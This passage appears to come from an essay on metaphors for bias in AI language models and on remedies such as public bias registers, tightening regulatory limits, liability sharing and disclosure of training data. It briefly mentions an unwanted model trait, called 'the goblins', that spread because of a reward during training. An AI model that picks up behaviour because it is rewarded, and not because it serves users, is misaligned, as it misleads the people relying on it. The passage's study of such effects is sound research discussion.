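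Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues use the looking-glass metaphor to argue for openness as a remedy for distortion. They want people to know how a system works, how an organisation uses it and what its long-term effects are. But people can know that a system distorts without knowing in which direction.

If a model is a blurry copy of the web, as Chiang describes it, then it is sensible to keep the originals, check answers against them and limit how much a model learns from other models. These precautions help against false statements and the loss of rare content. They would not have prevented the goblins, which spread because of a reward, and a more accurate copy of the web would still contain the web's prejudices.

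Calling a model an amplifier draws attention to training and makes the developer responsible for its effects. This fits the evidence from Llama 3.1, but it may lead people to expect a single control that turns traits up or down. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to state a moral principle before answering made them say "no" to both versions less often, but it also led some to say "yes" to both. Asking them to argue against their first answer made the original problem worse.

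Most of the remedies Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose do not depend on the choice of metaphor. They want a public register of biases, based on repeated independent tests that cover covert bias. Regulators could set limits on bias that tighten over time, as they do for the energy use of refrigerators, or keep heavily biased models out of high-stakes work. Developers could also pay a tax on bias and share liability with the companies that use their models. The researchers also ask for access to models saved after each stage of training and for disclosure of data sources, which would let outsiders test whether a bias came from the data or from later training.
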